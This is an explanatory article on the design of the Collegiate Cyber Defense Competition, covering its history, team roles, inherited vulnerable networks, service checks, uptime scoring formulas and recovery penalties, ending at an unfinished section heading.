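# Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition design: inherited networks, service uptime and business injects

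## What the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition is

The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC) is an annual contest in the United States in which teams of up to eight college students run and defend the computer network of a made-up company. Each team takes over an identical network, which the organisers have deliberately left weak. The students have to keep the company's website, email and other systems working, answer requests from its managers and customers, and keep out security professionals who try to break in throughout the event. AI defenders and AI-assisted attackers also took part in 2025 and 2026.

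### Origins and size

The idea came out of a meeting in San Antonio, Texas, on 27 and 28 February 2004, where educators, students and people from government and industry discussed whether colleges could hold regular security exercises with a common structure. The University of Texas at San Antonio then agreed to host a first event for the southwestern region in April 2005, through its Center for Infrastructure Assurance and Security (CIAS). NCCDC (the national organisation, whose final has the same name) gives the April date in *Our History*, as does CIAS on its competition page, but an early paper, *The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition*, gives March.

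CCDC students take over a network that is already running. This is closer to what a new hire in an IT department faces than designing a network and protecting it over a semester, as students do in other exercises.

CIAS lists five schools in 2005, 44 in 2007, 109 in 2011 and 241 in 2019. Its participant figures rise from 40 to 2,880 over the same period. Up to 2009, each figure is exactly eight times the number of schools, and from 2011 it is twelve times that number, or within a dozen of it. A full team has eight members and a full roster has twelve, so CIAS seems to have estimated participation from the number of schools rather than counted participants.

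More recent numbers are lower. More than 200 colleges took part in the 2025 season, according to CIAS's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup* (2025). Dwyer's *SCSU Cyber Competition Club defends state championship* (2026) gives over 1,500 competitors a year from more than 170 colleges. That is about nine students per college, which roughly fits teams of eight with an occasional substitute, so 1,500 is probably the better estimate of the contest's current size. NCCDC estimates that more than 17,000 students have competed in over 300 events since the contest began.

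### From qualifier to national final

CCDC has nine regions: Mid-Atlantic, Midwest, Northeast, Pacific Rim, Rocky Mountain, Southeast, Southwest, Western and At-Large. NCCDC's *Registration* lists the 2026 qualifiers from mid-January to 21 February, the regional events from the end of February to 29 March, and the start of the national final on 24 April.

Qualifiers differ by region. According to SWCCDC's *What is CCDC?*, the Southwest region holds a remote half-day event and sends the top eight teams to a three-day regional in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The Midwest picks state champions. Murray State University's *Cyber Team places first in Kentucky* (2026) reports that the university won Kentucky's place in a qualifier that 17 teams from five states played on the same day. Western teams can start as early as November, at invitational events that Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense* describes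 as open to anyone.

Qualifiers also vary in content, so a good result can mean different things in different regions. According to NCCDC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, teams in qualifiers earn points by solving challenges, removing malware (hostile software) and correcting bad settings, and don't face the full mix of running services and answering business tasks until the regionals. But the Mid-Atlantic qualifier already included services, business tasks and live attackers, according to National CyberWatch Center's *2025 Mid-Atlantic Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition Qualifier Team Packet* (2025), the document that gives competitors the scenario, network and scoring before the event.

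Each regional winner goes to the national final. Runners-up compete in an online wildcard event, and its winner takes the tenth spot in the final. Regis University (2026) reported that the University of Colorado Boulder won the Rocky Mountain regional in March, while Brigham Young University came second and went to the wildcard on 8 April. The ten finalists of 2026 competed online on 24 and 25 April. Dakota State University won, ahead of the University of Virginia and Western Washington University, according to Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026).

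### What the students are defending

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers. Each kind of task it performs for them is a service, such as sending back a web page, delivering an email, or looking up the numeric address behind a website's name. One server can run several services, and a service can fail while the server is still on.

A firewall is a device or program that sits where networks meet and allows or blocks traffic according to a list of rules. The rules must be strict enough to keep attackers out without also blocking customers. The defenders start with administrator access, which the attackers want. It gives control over a whole machine, including the ability to create accounts, install software, read any file and switch services off.

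At the 2025 Mid-Atlantic qualifier, National CyberWatch Center gave each team ten virtual machines (computers simulated in software on a larger one): seven servers, two workstations of the kind an employee would use, and a firewall. The servers ran a mix of Windows and several versions of Linux, and their services included an online shop, webmail and name lookup. At the 2026 Pacific Rim regional, each eight-person team had 13 computers, according to Western Washington University's *WWU Cyber Defense Team claims third place at national cybersecurity competition* (2026).

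Securing a machine often conflicts with keeping it working. Clay Molitor, captain of the Western Washington team, singled out Active Directory, the Microsoft software that manages a company's user accounts. He said protecting it is critical, but "we must be careful to not break it".

### Who does what

CCDC organisers name everybody at an event by colour. The official definitions for the 2026 season are in NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), and with a little filling-in from the regions they come to this:

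| Team | Who they are | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Up to eight students from one college | Run and defend the network |
| Red | Professional penetration testers, people whose job is breaking into systems with the owner's permission | Attack every blue team's network |
| White | Competition officials | Watch the teams, enforce the rules, grade the business tasks |
| Black | Technical and operations staff | Build and run the competition network |
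| Orange | Volunteers | Play customers and employees of the company |
| Gold | Volunteers and event staff | Handle logistics, communication and support |

Members of the orange team ask for help, complain and try to use the systems, and SWCCDC warns that they may not be who they claim to be. At the Pacific Rim regional, they asked students to help kill a spider and remove Russian hackers from the walls. Western Washington University describes these calls as a planned distraction, and the judges scored how the students handled them.

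The meanings of the team colours vary by competition and year, and black and gold cause the most confusion. In the 2024 national rules, reproduced in Florida Tech's *Rules*, gold meant the officials who organised and ran the competition, and black meant support staff who gave technical help and carried messages. The 2026 rules more or less swap the two. In the Mid-Atlantic packet, the black team consists of judges who sit with teams playing from their own campuses, and a green team handles technical support and hospitality. In the Southwest, green means sponsors who come to watch and often to hire. The national, Northeast and Southwest organisers now all use black for the people who build and run the network.

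Most of these people are unpaid. Noah Magill writes in *CCDC*, an essay on his four years as a competitor, that organisers have to coordinate close to 100 volunteers.

A blue team draws its eight players from a roster of up to twelve full-time students, with no more than two graduate students on the team. Each college may enter one team. NCCDC also allows exhibition teams, which play but cannot win or be ranked.

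Once an event starts, coaches may not advise their teams, even overnight between two days of play. Students may bring printed books and checklists, but no phones, laptops or memory sticks without permission. On the internet they may use only free, public material that any other team could reach. Software that team members wrote needs officials' approval, must have been public for at least three months, and becomes available to every rival under that event's rules on shared tools. NCCDC says the aim is to create "as level a playing field as possible".

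### One competition day

The Mid-Atlantic qualifier of 18 January 2025 took place in a single day. At 8 a.m. the teams logged in to a web portal, where a message asked them to confirm that they were ready. At 9 a.m. the judges released what they call the drop flag, a notice that the competition had begun. The teams' network passwords started to work at that moment, and scoring began at the same time, so National CyberWatch Center gave the teams no time to explore the network before they were scored.

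From then until 4 p.m., the red team attacked while a program called the scoring engine tested the services at random intervals. Meanwhile, business tasks, called injects, arrived through the portal with deadlines, and the students submitted their answers there, usually as PDF files. The portal's clock ran on Central time, an hour behind the teams' own. Scoring stopped at 4 p.m., and the judges settled the scores and presented the results at 4.30.

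Whether the attackers, known as the red team, get a head start depends on the region. In the Southwest, according to SWCCDC, they begin at the same time as the students and with no prior knowledge of the systems. In the Southeast, Magill writes, the organisers let them plant their access beforehand, so they already control the machines when the students start. Students therefore spend their first hours blocking entry in the Southwest and looking for existing intrusions in the Southeast. In both regions, the red team may delete files and stop services once inside.

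Teams have to work fast. Dwyer reports that Minnesota's state event in January 2026 had 30 timed tasks in eight hours, or one every 16 minutes on average. Derya Yavuz Ionescu, who captained the sixth-placed team at the 2026 national final, said her teammates each had a list of things to do as soon as they got to the keyboard. According to UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026), one of the team's worst stretches came when the systems that check users' identities went offline. The students had to rebuild them from scratch while business requests kept coming in.

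Regional and national events last more than one day. NECCDL's *Northeast Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition 2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026) schedules six hours of competition on Friday and five on Saturday, with a lunch break in each. On Sunday morning, the red, black and white teams explain to the students what happened. The 2026 Southwest regional had 16 hours of play. CIAS lists eight or more hours a day for the national final.

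Students know little about how they are doing during the competition. NCCDC allows no running totals, though officials may show the teams' rankings at the start of each day. In the Mid-Atlantic event, teams could see whether their own services were passing the tests, but not their marks for injects or incident reports (written accounts of attacks they had detected). Magill, whose team won the 2024 national final, recalls that on the second morning the organisers displayed the leading team numbers in several categories and his team's number appeared in none of them.

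### What earns and loses points

Under Rule 9 of the national rules, teams gain points for keeping services working and completing injects, and lose points for successful intrusions by the red team, for breaking service level agreements and for using recovery services. A service level agreement is a promise about how reliably a service will run, so a team breaks it by letting the service stay down too long. A recovery service is help from the staff in restoring a system, such as resetting a wrecked server to its pre-competition state.

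Nothing in that list rewards security for its own sake. A team that unplugged its servers would be very hard to break into, but it would score badly because customers could no longer reach its services. NECCDL tells competitors that they lose points for security measures that hurt the business, and that business decisions that open security gaps can get them hacked.

### How it differs from capture-the-flag

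Most hacking contests are a different kind, called capture-the-flag. A flag is a hidden piece of text, and finding it proves that a player has solved a problem. In the Jeopardy-style version, contestants work through separate puzzles. BSidesNoVA, a security conference, ran one in 2026 for individuals and teams of up to four. In other versions, teams attack each other. In the 2026 contest described in MITRE's *Schedule*, each team first built its own secure design, and teams whose designs passed testing could then earn points by attacking the other teams' designs.

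CCDC teams may not attack anyone. Rule 4.10 lets them examine their own systems, but officials immediately disqualify a team for offensive activity against any system outside its assigned network. The Mid-Atlantic rules prohibit even scanning another machine to see which connections it accepts, and they protect the red team as well as rival students. A blue team may cut off a suspicious connection to its own network but may not pursue the attacker back to their system. The red team comes closer to hunting for flags, since in the Mid-Atlantic its members try to take specific files from each blue team's machines and leave others behind.

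## The inherited network

CCDC is an "inherit and defend" competition, a term from National CyberWatch Center's *Preparing for the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC)*, a guide for new teams. Inheritance here means four things:

- Every team starts with the same machines, software and settings.
- Other people built the network, and the students had no say in its design.
- It contains weaknesses. Students can guess some of them from the team packet, such as old software, and have to find the rest.
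- Nobody promises that any part of it works or is secure.

If a service is down when the students first log in, the organisers may have handed it over broken, rather than an attacker having taken it down. One competitor quoted in the guide recalls that a Windows name-lookup server was already not responding when the team arrived. Another found programs waiting for outside connections on every Windows machine, along with rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. Teams at past events have also found keyboards set to foreign languages and the wrong cables.

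The scenario includes a reason for the network's disorder. In the guide's sample opening letter, the company has just hired the students, who know very little about its network, and unhappy employees may have sabotaged it.

### Exercises where defenders build the network

In the Cyber-Defense Exercise of the US National Security Agency (NSA), by contrast, military academies designed and built the networks they defended. Petullo, Moses and colleagues, in *The Use of Cyber-Defense Exercises in Undergraduate Computing Education* (2016), describe how the US Military Academy prepared. Six cadets set up the core of the network in the autumn, and about 20 more joined in the spring to add services and plan how to handle intrusions. The scored part lasted four days. Cadets worked from about 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., and attacks continued overnight.

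A year gives defenders enough time to design out some weaknesses. Two cadets and a faculty adviser wrote SimpleFlow, an addition to the Linux operating system that tracks which programs have read a confidential file and marks whatever those programs send over the network. A filter then blocks the marked traffic and sends back fake replies, so the defenders learn how the attacker tries to get the data out. CCDC students could hardly build something like this in the hours after they first see their network.

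Cadets in the NSA exercise did inherit some machines. The NSA supplied the workstations that stood in for the academy's users, often with outdated software and rootkits, and the rules prohibited some security updates. But cadets could try to clean the workstations before connecting them, and the network around them was their own. Later in the exercise, the NSA might also order them to add an unfamiliar machine, probably full of malware, at short notice.

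I think the main difference is what a good result means. In the NSA exercise, it reflected months of design and teaching as well as four days of defence. Petullo and colleagues report that cadets made hasty decisions and overlooked vulnerabilities when the academy squeezed its preparation into half a semester. A low score could therefore come from a poor network or from poor defence of a decent one. CCDC rules out the first explanation by giving every team the same network, but it doesn't test whether students can design a sound one.

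### The 2025 Mid-Atlantic network

The 2025 Mid-Atlantic qualifier is a good example because National CyberWatch Center published its layout in detail. The firewall joined three zones:

| Zone | Machine | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Windows Server 2019 | Remote access, and Docker, which runs programs in self-contained packages called containers |
| Internal | Debian 10 | Name lookup and clock time |
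| User | Ubuntu 18 | Website |
| User | Windows Server 2019 | User accounts (Active Directory), name lookup, assigning network addresses |
| User | Ubuntu workstation | Employee's computer |
| Public | Splunk 9.1.1 | Collecting and searching logs |
| Public | CentOS 7 | Online shop |
| Public | Fedora 21 | Webmail and other web applications |
| Joins all three | Palo Alto firewall, version 11.0.0 | Filtering traffic |

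These are nine of the ten machines. The organisers promised two workstations but listed an address for only one, so students had to check even the official description against what they found.

Several of the systems were old. Fedora 21 was released in 2014 and stopped receiving security fixes in 2015, more than nine years before the event. Free support for CentOS 7 and Debian 10 had ended in mid-2024. A red-team member writing for Cobalt Strike, which makes software for simulating attacks, says CCDC usually gives students outdated systems so that the attackers have an easy way in.

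The zone names are a little misleading, because all seven servers had a public address as well as an internal one, including the server that managed the company's user accounts. The firewall translated between the two. Team 1's online shop, for example, had the internal address 172.20.241.30 and the public address 172.25.21.11. Team 2's shop had the same internal address but the public address 172.25.22.11.

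The machines also depended on each other in ways that a list of them doesn't show. Webmail ran in the public zone, but the test of whether employees could collect their email used account names from Active Directory, which ran in the user zone. If the mail server also checked passwords against Active Directory, as seems likely, a firewall rule that blocked traffic between the two zones would have stopped employees from reading their mail even though nobody had touched the mail server.

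The National CyberWatch Center printed the firewall's username, "admin", and password, "Changeme123", in the team packet. Any machine in the user zone could open the firewall's control page in a browser, so an intruder on the employee's workstation needed only that password to rewrite the rules for the whole network.

### The first hour

A default password lets an attacker log in just as an administrator would, without exploiting a software flaw. Because the networks are identical, a password that works against one team works against every other team that hasn't changed it. NECCDL, which runs the Northeast events, warns students that the red team also receives the team packet, so "All passwords are compromised."

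The competition starts as a race between attackers breaking into machines and students securing them. Fuller's *How to Win CCDC* (2026), a presentation by a red-team member, describes what attackers do in the first five minutes: they add accounts and backdoors, copy passwords, start recording keystrokes and uninstall security fixes. The Cobalt Strike writer describes trying to get into more than ten networks before the students take their weak machines offline to secure them.

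Once an intruder has gained access, changing the password is no longer enough. An intruder who has added a second account can keep using it, and one who records keystrokes will see the new password as the student types it. NECCDL therefore advises students who remove an attacker's program from a computer to treat that computer's password as stolen. It also warns against using one password on several machines.

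When students complain that the attackers must have used very advanced tools, Fuller replies that the attackers found default credentials. That is one side's account, but it fits the results of another contest. At Iowa State University's 2026 high-school event, 5 of the 11 teams still had default credentials, according to ISUCDC's *Red Team Debrief* (2026).

Teams change the administrator passwords first, beginning with the firewall's. In the Mid-Atlantic competition, students could change these freely. Changing ordinary users' passwords was harder because the scoring engine logged in to some services as an employee, so teams had to report those changes to the officials or risk failing the service checks.

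Next, the students need a list of what each machine is for and which connections it needs. Without it, they can't write firewall rules that block everything else. Fuller recommends filtering in both directions, since an attacker's program usually has to connect back to the attacker from inside the network. But a team that blocks too much will cut off its own customers. One coach quoted in the CyberWatch guide saw overly strict firewall rules block the scoring engine.

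The students must also look for access that someone has already set up. The obvious places to check are unknown accounts, scheduled tasks and programs that run at startup. An administrator can also log in to a Linux server with a cryptographic key instead of a password, and NECCDL warns that attackers may change the server's settings so that it accepts keys from a second file. They may also alter the Linux login software so that one fixed password opens every account. Both methods still work after a student changes every password on the machine.

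Experienced people disagree about security updates. The CyberWatch guide lists patching among the basics, while Fuller thinks teams patch too much and should fix only what attackers are likely to exploit. In a network like the Mid-Atlantic one, Fuller's advice seems better for the first hour, because Fedora 21 had no recent fixes to install and changing a password takes seconds.

Eight students responsible for ten machines have to leave some work for later. A competitor in the guide describes a team that lost control of its firewall and had to reset it. The students weren't prepared for the reset and didn't know how to find the rules the red team had added, and their score suffered immediately.

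### A company that absorbs another

The 2026 Northeast season made students responsible for two inherited companies instead of one. In NECCDL's *2026 Season Qualifier Blue Team Packet* (2026), the students have just joined ChefOps, a firm that runs computer systems for food businesses. Its first client is Ocean Crest Kitchens, a regional restaurant chain that is modernising old systems.

By the March regional, described in NECCDL's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026), the team in the scenario had upgraded the client's networks and joined them to ChefOps's own. The students were responsible for this integration and had supposedly done it themselves, but they actually had to discover how it worked. Joining the networks also makes a break-in more dangerous, because an intruder who gets into a neglected restaurant system may be able to reach the service provider, depending on how the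 two networks connect. Mergers are a natural theme for CCDC, and the national competition used one in its 19th season, according to IBM.

NECCDL gave teams less information than the Mid-Atlantic organisers did. For the qualifier, it listed 21 technologies that might appear and confirmed nine of them, including Active Directory, WordPress and the pfSense firewall. It released the login details only when scoring began.

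Northeast students could look around part of the network at an optional two-hour session a week before the qualifier. They could keep notes, screenshots and the results of their own scans, but NECCDL did not let them take away configuration files or copies of machines, so they couldn't rehearse on an exact copy of the network.

### Rules against replacing the network

A team could avoid most of this work by replacing the old systems with ones it already understood. Organisers restrict this in several ways.

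Since at least the 2026 season, NCCDC has prohibited teams from moving a scored service to another system or repackaging it in a container unless an inject or the local rules allow it. The 2024 national rules, as Florida Tech reproduced them, contain no similar ban, and the undated CyberWatch guide suggests that a team might switch its email server to a different operating system if the service kept exactly the same functions.

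Regional rules differ on how teams may change the network. At the 2025 Mid-Atlantic qualifier, teams could move a service between servers as long as its public address stayed the same. They could not change the names or addresses of the machines, add or remove computers, or turn an employee's workstation into a server. The 2026 Northeast rules allow containers, but NECCDL warns that the orange team will check whether the application's existing business functions still work.

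The rules on team-written tools limit what students can prepare. A team must make a tool public three months ahead, declare it to officials and then freeze it, after which nobody may change it without permission. In 2024, the freeze began at least 30 days before a tool's first use and lasted until the team's final event of the season. Regions now set their own deadlines. In the Northeast, teams submit their tools a week before each competition and can adapt them between the January qualifier and the regional, based on what they saw in the qualifier.

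NCCDC has also banned scripts that deliberately break normal functions. Its examples are a script that stops every Linux user from opening a command line and one that cuts every outgoing connection after 30 seconds. A team could run either script without learning anything about the network, and it would hamper attackers, but it would also disrupt legitimate work.

Teams can ask staff to restore a server, but doing so uses up limited points. In the Northeast, restoring a server to its pre-competition state takes a base of 30 points from a budget of 1,000. For successive requests that draw on the budget, the base is multiplied by 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and then 13. If a team requests only server restorations, the first takes 30 points and the seventh takes 390. Seven take 990 in total, which leaves too few points for an eighth. The restored server also has its original weaknesses, so the students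 have to secure it again against attackers who already know them.

### Prepared images and careful migrations

Suppose a team builds a mail server image (a ready-to-run copy of a system) in the autumn, publishes it three months before the competition and gets it approved. When the competition starts, the students replace the company's mail server with this image, give it the same public address and have mail working within minutes.

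The 2026 national rules probably prohibit this without special permission, but NCCDC doesn't define migration, and a team might argue that it had rebuilt the service on the same machine rather than moved it. The Northeast rules would allow a containerized version, subject to the orange team's checks. In the 2025 Mid-Atlantic packet, National CyberWatch Center let teams reconfigure servers as needed, so whether this was allowed would have depended on the officials and on that year's national rules.

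The team's decision to rebuild the server is reasonable in one respect. Companies often rebuild a suspect server from a clean copy because it is hard to be sure that an intruder has been removed. But a company normally knows the system it is rebuilding, whereas these students replaced the server before finding out who used it, what messages it held and which other machines relied on it. They kept its address but discarded most of what they had inherited. If they now copy the company's old web application onto the new system to restore its functions, they will also copy any flaws in the application.

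A clean image made months earlier does avoid one problem with ordinary backups. The CyberWatch guide notes that attackers have sometimes broken in so early that the copies teams later restored contained the intrusion. But David Cowen, captain of the national red team in 2013, warned against relying on reinstallation, partly for a reason that still applies to a clean image. Reinstalling takes a service down, which loses the team points, and the attackers know that the team is in a hurry to bring it back.

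A team might study the Fedora mail server before replacing it. The students list its accounts, copy the stored messages, find that it depends on Active Directory and set up the same service on a newer system. They test the new server, switch the public address to it and keep the old one until they know nothing is missing. This is good administration, and injects sometimes require similar work. One example in the guide is moving websites from one web-server program to another with no downtime.

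This team has clearly inherited the network, because it had to understand the old server to replace it. But the national rule prohibits this work, like the image swap, unless the team has an inject or local permission.

NCCDC gives no reason for drawing the line there. Ease of enforcement may be one reason, since officials can more easily see that a service has moved than judge how well the students understood it. The Northeast approach seems closer to the competition's purpose because it permits careful migrations and penalises those that lose something the business needs. But it relies on orange-team volunteers checking the right functions. If they open only the front page of a website, the prepared image will also pass.

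### What identical starting states make comparable

All teams start with the same network, so differences in their results come from what happens after the start rather than from a worse firewall or an older mail server. The CyberWatch guide lists further measures with the same aim: teams receive the same tasks at the same time, have equal bandwidth to the competition network and face the same attacks.

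That still includes a good deal of luck, especially in the attacks. The Cobalt Strike writer describes scripts failing in the opening minutes and each red-team member then scrambling for whatever access they could get. If the attackers reach a team's network ten minutes late, that team has ten more minutes to change its passwords. The advantage may last all day, because the team can keep out intruders whom other teams have to find and remove.

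At one national final, hotel staff plugged a small fridge into the red team's electrical circuit. The attackers lost power and fell five to ten minutes behind. Every blue team got the same extra time, but presumably those that were about to secure their machines benefited most.

Teams also differ in how much they already know. According to the CyberWatch guide, experienced teams have packets from past competitions, and organisers seem to reuse parts of their networks. In the 2025 packet, National CyberWatch Center wrote that it had "updated" Splunk, which suggests that at least this server had appeared before. A college that competes every year may therefore recognise systems that are new to a first-time team.

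The choice of machines also affects which teams do well. Five of the seven Mid-Atlantic servers, counting Splunk, appear to have run Linux. A team with strong Linux administrators would have had an advantage over one whose best people knew Windows, and a different network could have reversed their order. Giving every team the same starting network makes the event fair, but one event can't separate general skill at taking over networks from familiarity with the systems in this one.

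## Service uptime and how it is measured

A service check is an automatic test of one service. The scoring engine uses the service roughly as a customer or employee would and records a pass or fail. Each pass earns points, and the passes over the whole event determine the team's uptime.

### What happens in a check

For the 2025 Mid-Atlantic qualifier, National CyberWatch Center described how the scoring engine checks websites, email and name lookup.

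To check a website, the engine requests a specific page, saves the server's response to a file and compares it with the expected page. The team gets the points only if the two match. An error message fails the check even though the server answered, and a page defaced by an intruder should fail too. The engine checks a page over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, in the same way.

Email needs two checks, because programs send mail with one protocol (SMTP) and collect it with another (here, POP3). For SMTP, the engine sends and receives a message through a valid account, imitating an employee who is away from the office. For POP3, it connects with usernames from Active Directory, runs a series of commands and checks the replies. Each successful test earns points.

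Name lookup is simpler to test. The engine sends the team's server a name to look up, and the team earns points for each request the server answers successfully.

The National CyberWatch Center expects students to test their own network and watch the results on the team portal, and not to keep asking officials whether a service works.

### Inside a scoring engine

ScoringEngine, an open-source program for contests between blue and red teams, works in rounds. According to ScoringEngine's *Overview*, a central process hands out the round's checks to worker processes, which run them and send back the output. Once every check has finished, the central process marks each one as passed or failed, saves the results and sleeps until the next round. A separate web page shows the scores.

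Organisers write a short definition for each service. The example in ScoringEngine's *Create New Service Check* is SSH, which gives a user a command line on a remote machine. The definition contains the machine's address, the points awarded for a pass (150), two user accounts and two tasks, each with text that the output must contain. In every round, the program picks one account and one task at random. If one account has stopped working, the team will fail about half its SSH checks, and the students may look for an unreliable connection when the problem is a wrong password.

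Some checks test much more than others. ScoringEngine's *Implemented Checks* says that the FTP check uploads a file, logs in again and downloads it, so a server that can't store files will fail. For a shared Windows folder, the program computes a fingerprint of one file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters the file. But the POP3 check only logs in, so a mail server that had lost every message would pass. The commands in the Mid-Atlantic version might reveal the loss.

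### Calculating uptime

Uptime is the weighted sum of passed checks divided by the weighted sum of all checks:

U = Σ(wᵢ × pᵢ) ÷ Σ(wᵢ × nᵢ)

For each service i, w is the value of one check, p is the number of checks passed and n is the number run. Failed checks add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator. This matches the Northeast rules, under which NECCDL gives more points for critical services and neither adds nor deducts points for a failed check.

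Suppose the engine checks ten equally valuable services every five minutes for eight hours. Each service gets 96 checks, for a total of 960. If one service is down for two hours, it fails 24 checks, and the team loses 24/960, or 2.5%, of its system score (the part of the total that comes from services).

If the name-lookup server fails for two hours and five other services fail with it, the team misses 6 × 24 = 144 checks and loses 15%. That is six times the loss from one service failing alone, so students should first repair the services that others depend on, even if those services are worth no more by themselves.

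The way organisers set up the checks determines whether a name-lookup failure spreads like this. In ScoringEngine, they can enter either a name or a numeric address for each machine. With a numeric address, the website check may still pass while customers, who type a name, can't find the site. But a mail server that finds Active Directory by name could fail its check with either setting.

If services have unequal values, the score lost in an outage depends on which service is down. If the online shop in the example counted three times as much as each of the other nine services, a team would lose 6.25% of the system score if the shop were down for two hours, and about 2.1% if any one of the others were down for the same time.

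Organisers can also vary the value of a check over the day. ScoringEngine's *SLA Penalties & Dynamic Scoring* describes an optional setting that doubles points in the first ten rounds and halves them from round 50. With ten equal services again, losing one for two hours would lower the service score by about 4.1% at the start of the day and about 1.5% at the end. The setting rewards teams that get an unfamiliar network working quickly.

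Under the formula, a team loses the same number of points for each missed check whether the service failed because of a student's typing mistake, an attack or a server that the organisers handed over broken.

Checking more often reduces the role of luck more than it changes the average score. Over eight hours of five-minute checks, a three-minute restart may fall between two checks and go undetected, or it may fail one check out of 96. In Lockdown, another student contest, the engine checks each service every 20 seconds, according to the *Lockdown v12 Blue Team Packet* (2022), so the same restart would fail about nine checks out of 1,440. The expected loss is about 0.6% of that service's points either way, but with 20-second checks every team that makes such a restart loses close to that amount. Random intervals, as in the Mid-Atlantic, prevent students from timing a restart to fit between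 checks.

### Three meanings of "up"

People can mean three things when they call a service up:

- **Reachable:** the machine answers and accepts a connection.
- **Functioning:** the service returns the right result.
- **Usable by staff:** employees can do their work with it.

The simplest way to test whether a machine is reachable is to ping it, or send it a short message that it should answer. Mid-Atlantic teams were supposed to keep every device answering pings, except for one connection on the firewall. But a machine can answer a ping after all its services have stopped, so National CyberWatch Center required services to be functional and to "serve the intended business purpose" as well as accept connections. Its web and email checks test at least part of this.

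A service can pass its uptime checks even when some employees cannot use it. Suppose a student finds 40 accounts on a server, recognises 10 of them and disables the rest. Thirty employees can no longer log in, but the website still returns the right page and the name server still answers. Email also passes if the scoring engine uses only the 10 remaining accounts.

At the 2026 Northeast regional, NECCDL tested at random whether a given employee could connect to a given system, and deducted five points for each failure. A team could recover the points if it explained the cause in an incident report, the red team confirmed the activity and the team's response was appropriate. A team could therefore recover points lost by locking an account that an intruder was using, but not those lost by locking out the sales department as a precaution.

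Tirefire, which gives advice on writing service checks, considers a service broken if it takes 30 seconds to respond, even if the technical limit allows it. Tirefire also recommends that organisers accept a few missed faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because students stop trusting the score when checks fail for no reason. That seems right for a competition, although measured uptime will be slightly too high.

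A team could also fake a reply that satisfies the scoring engine, which is one reason some contests have people try the services themselves.

### Service level agreements and firewalls

A team doesn't earn points for a failed check, and it loses points it has already earned if it violates a service level agreement (SLA). NCCDC sets no national threshold or point penalty for SLA violations, so both depend on the event.

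ScoringEngine can penalise a team when a service fails several checks in a row, but organisers have to switch this on. By default, the team loses 10% of the service's earned points at the fifth failure in a row and another 10% with each further failure, up to 50%. In a stricter mode, the percentage doubles with each failure.

With checks every five minutes, the penalty would start after about 25 minutes and reach its limit after about 45. In the example with ten equal services, the service that was down for two hours passed 72 of its 96 checks. If the penalty still stands once the service is working again, which ScoringEngine's documentation doesn't make clear, the team loses credit for half of those 72 checks as well as the 24 that failed. That is a loss of 60 out of 960, or 6.25%, instead of 2.5%. For the name-lookup failure, the loss rises from 15% to 37.5%. Several short outages can therefore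 lose a team far fewer points than one long outage with the same total downtime.

The Northeast rules focus more on what the team did. NECCDL treats disabling or disconnecting a network service as unauthorised and may give a team that does so an SLA violation, depending on how serious the action was and how critical the service was. A team that switches off its online shop to stop an attack may therefore lose more points than one whose shop crashes for the same length of time.

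Under national rule 4.11, teams are solely responsible for any firewall rule or other defensive measure that interferes with the scoring engine or with manual checks. It makes sense to apply this even when a student blocks the engine by accident while trying to stop an intruder, because a firewall rule that blocks the engine will often block customers too. If officials excused such mistakes, they would also have to investigate the cause of every outage before scoring it.

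Automatic blocking is particularly risky. If a student changes an employee's password and forgets to tell the officials, the scoring engine keeps trying the old one. The team's security software may treat the repeated failures as an attack and block the engine's address, causing services that don't use that password to fail too. Mid-Atlantic students also can't allow only familiar addresses, because the organisers may send both ordinary and suspicious traffic from random addresses.

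Iowa State University, which runs its own student defence contests on a simulated internet called ISEAGE, has a stricter rule about addresses. ISEAGE's *Competition Rules* forbid teams to block addresses by hand but allow software that blocks a connection for a few minutes after several failed logins. Teams may not give the scoring program special treatment either. To place, a team also needs at least 60% uptime. In the example with ten equal services, a team that lost every service for more than three hours and 12 minutes could not place, however well it did at everything else.

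### The price of recovery

NECCDL charges for help so that students will try to solve problems themselves but still ask when they need to.

Each penalized request for a server rebuild takes points from the team's 1,000-point budget. The deduction grows with repeated requests because it is multiplied by successive Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). ISEAGE deducts a flat 75 points for each reinstallation.

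| Rebuild | Northeast multiplier | Northeast price | Northeast total | ISEAGE total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 75 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 60 | 150 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 | 120 | 225 |
| 4 | 3 | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| 5 | 5 | 150 | 360 | 375 |
| 6 | 8 | 240 | 600 | 450 |
| 7 | 13 | 390 | 990 | 525 |

Points in the two contests aren't worth the same, so the table can't show which contest has the heavier penalties, but it does show how differently they grow. In the Northeast, the first two mistakes carry small penalties and the seventh takes almost two-fifths of the budget, while at Iowa State the seventh carries the same penalty as the first. According to ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*, an Iowa State team loses 100 points when the red team captures one of the files that stand for company data. The penalty for a reinstallation is three-quarters of that.

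In the Northeast, the order of a team's requests affects how many points it loses. A password reset has a base deduction of 10 points but raises the multiplier just as a rebuild does. A team that requests two resets and then a rebuild loses 10 + 10 + 60 = 80 points, while one that requests the rebuild first loses 30 + 10 + 20 = 60. Each failed employee check takes a fixed five points from the same pool.

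Whether a rebuild is worth its point penalty depends on how long the server would otherwise stay down. For example, if the server runs one service that earns five points every five minutes, the first rebuild loses the team as many points as 30 minutes of downtime. The seventh loses as many as six and a half hours of downtime, so by then the students would usually score higher if they kept trying to repair the server themselves, or even abandoned it.

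A team can also lose more than the listed penalty when it has a server restored. NECCDL doesn't give back points for the checks a team misses while it waits, and the staff won't rebuild servers near the end of the competition. At Iowa State, a team that restores an old copy of a server without backing up its users' files can lose usability points as well. Mid-Atlantic students could restart a frozen machine themselves, but this didn't return it to its original state, and the organisers imposed a penalty if staff had to reset it.

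The Northeast competition deducts points for recoveries from the system score, not the score for business tasks. Two teams with the same uptime can therefore have different system scores if one used several rebuilds. To compare how well teams kept their services running, a researcher would need the record of checks as well as the final score.

### How an availability requirement changes the result

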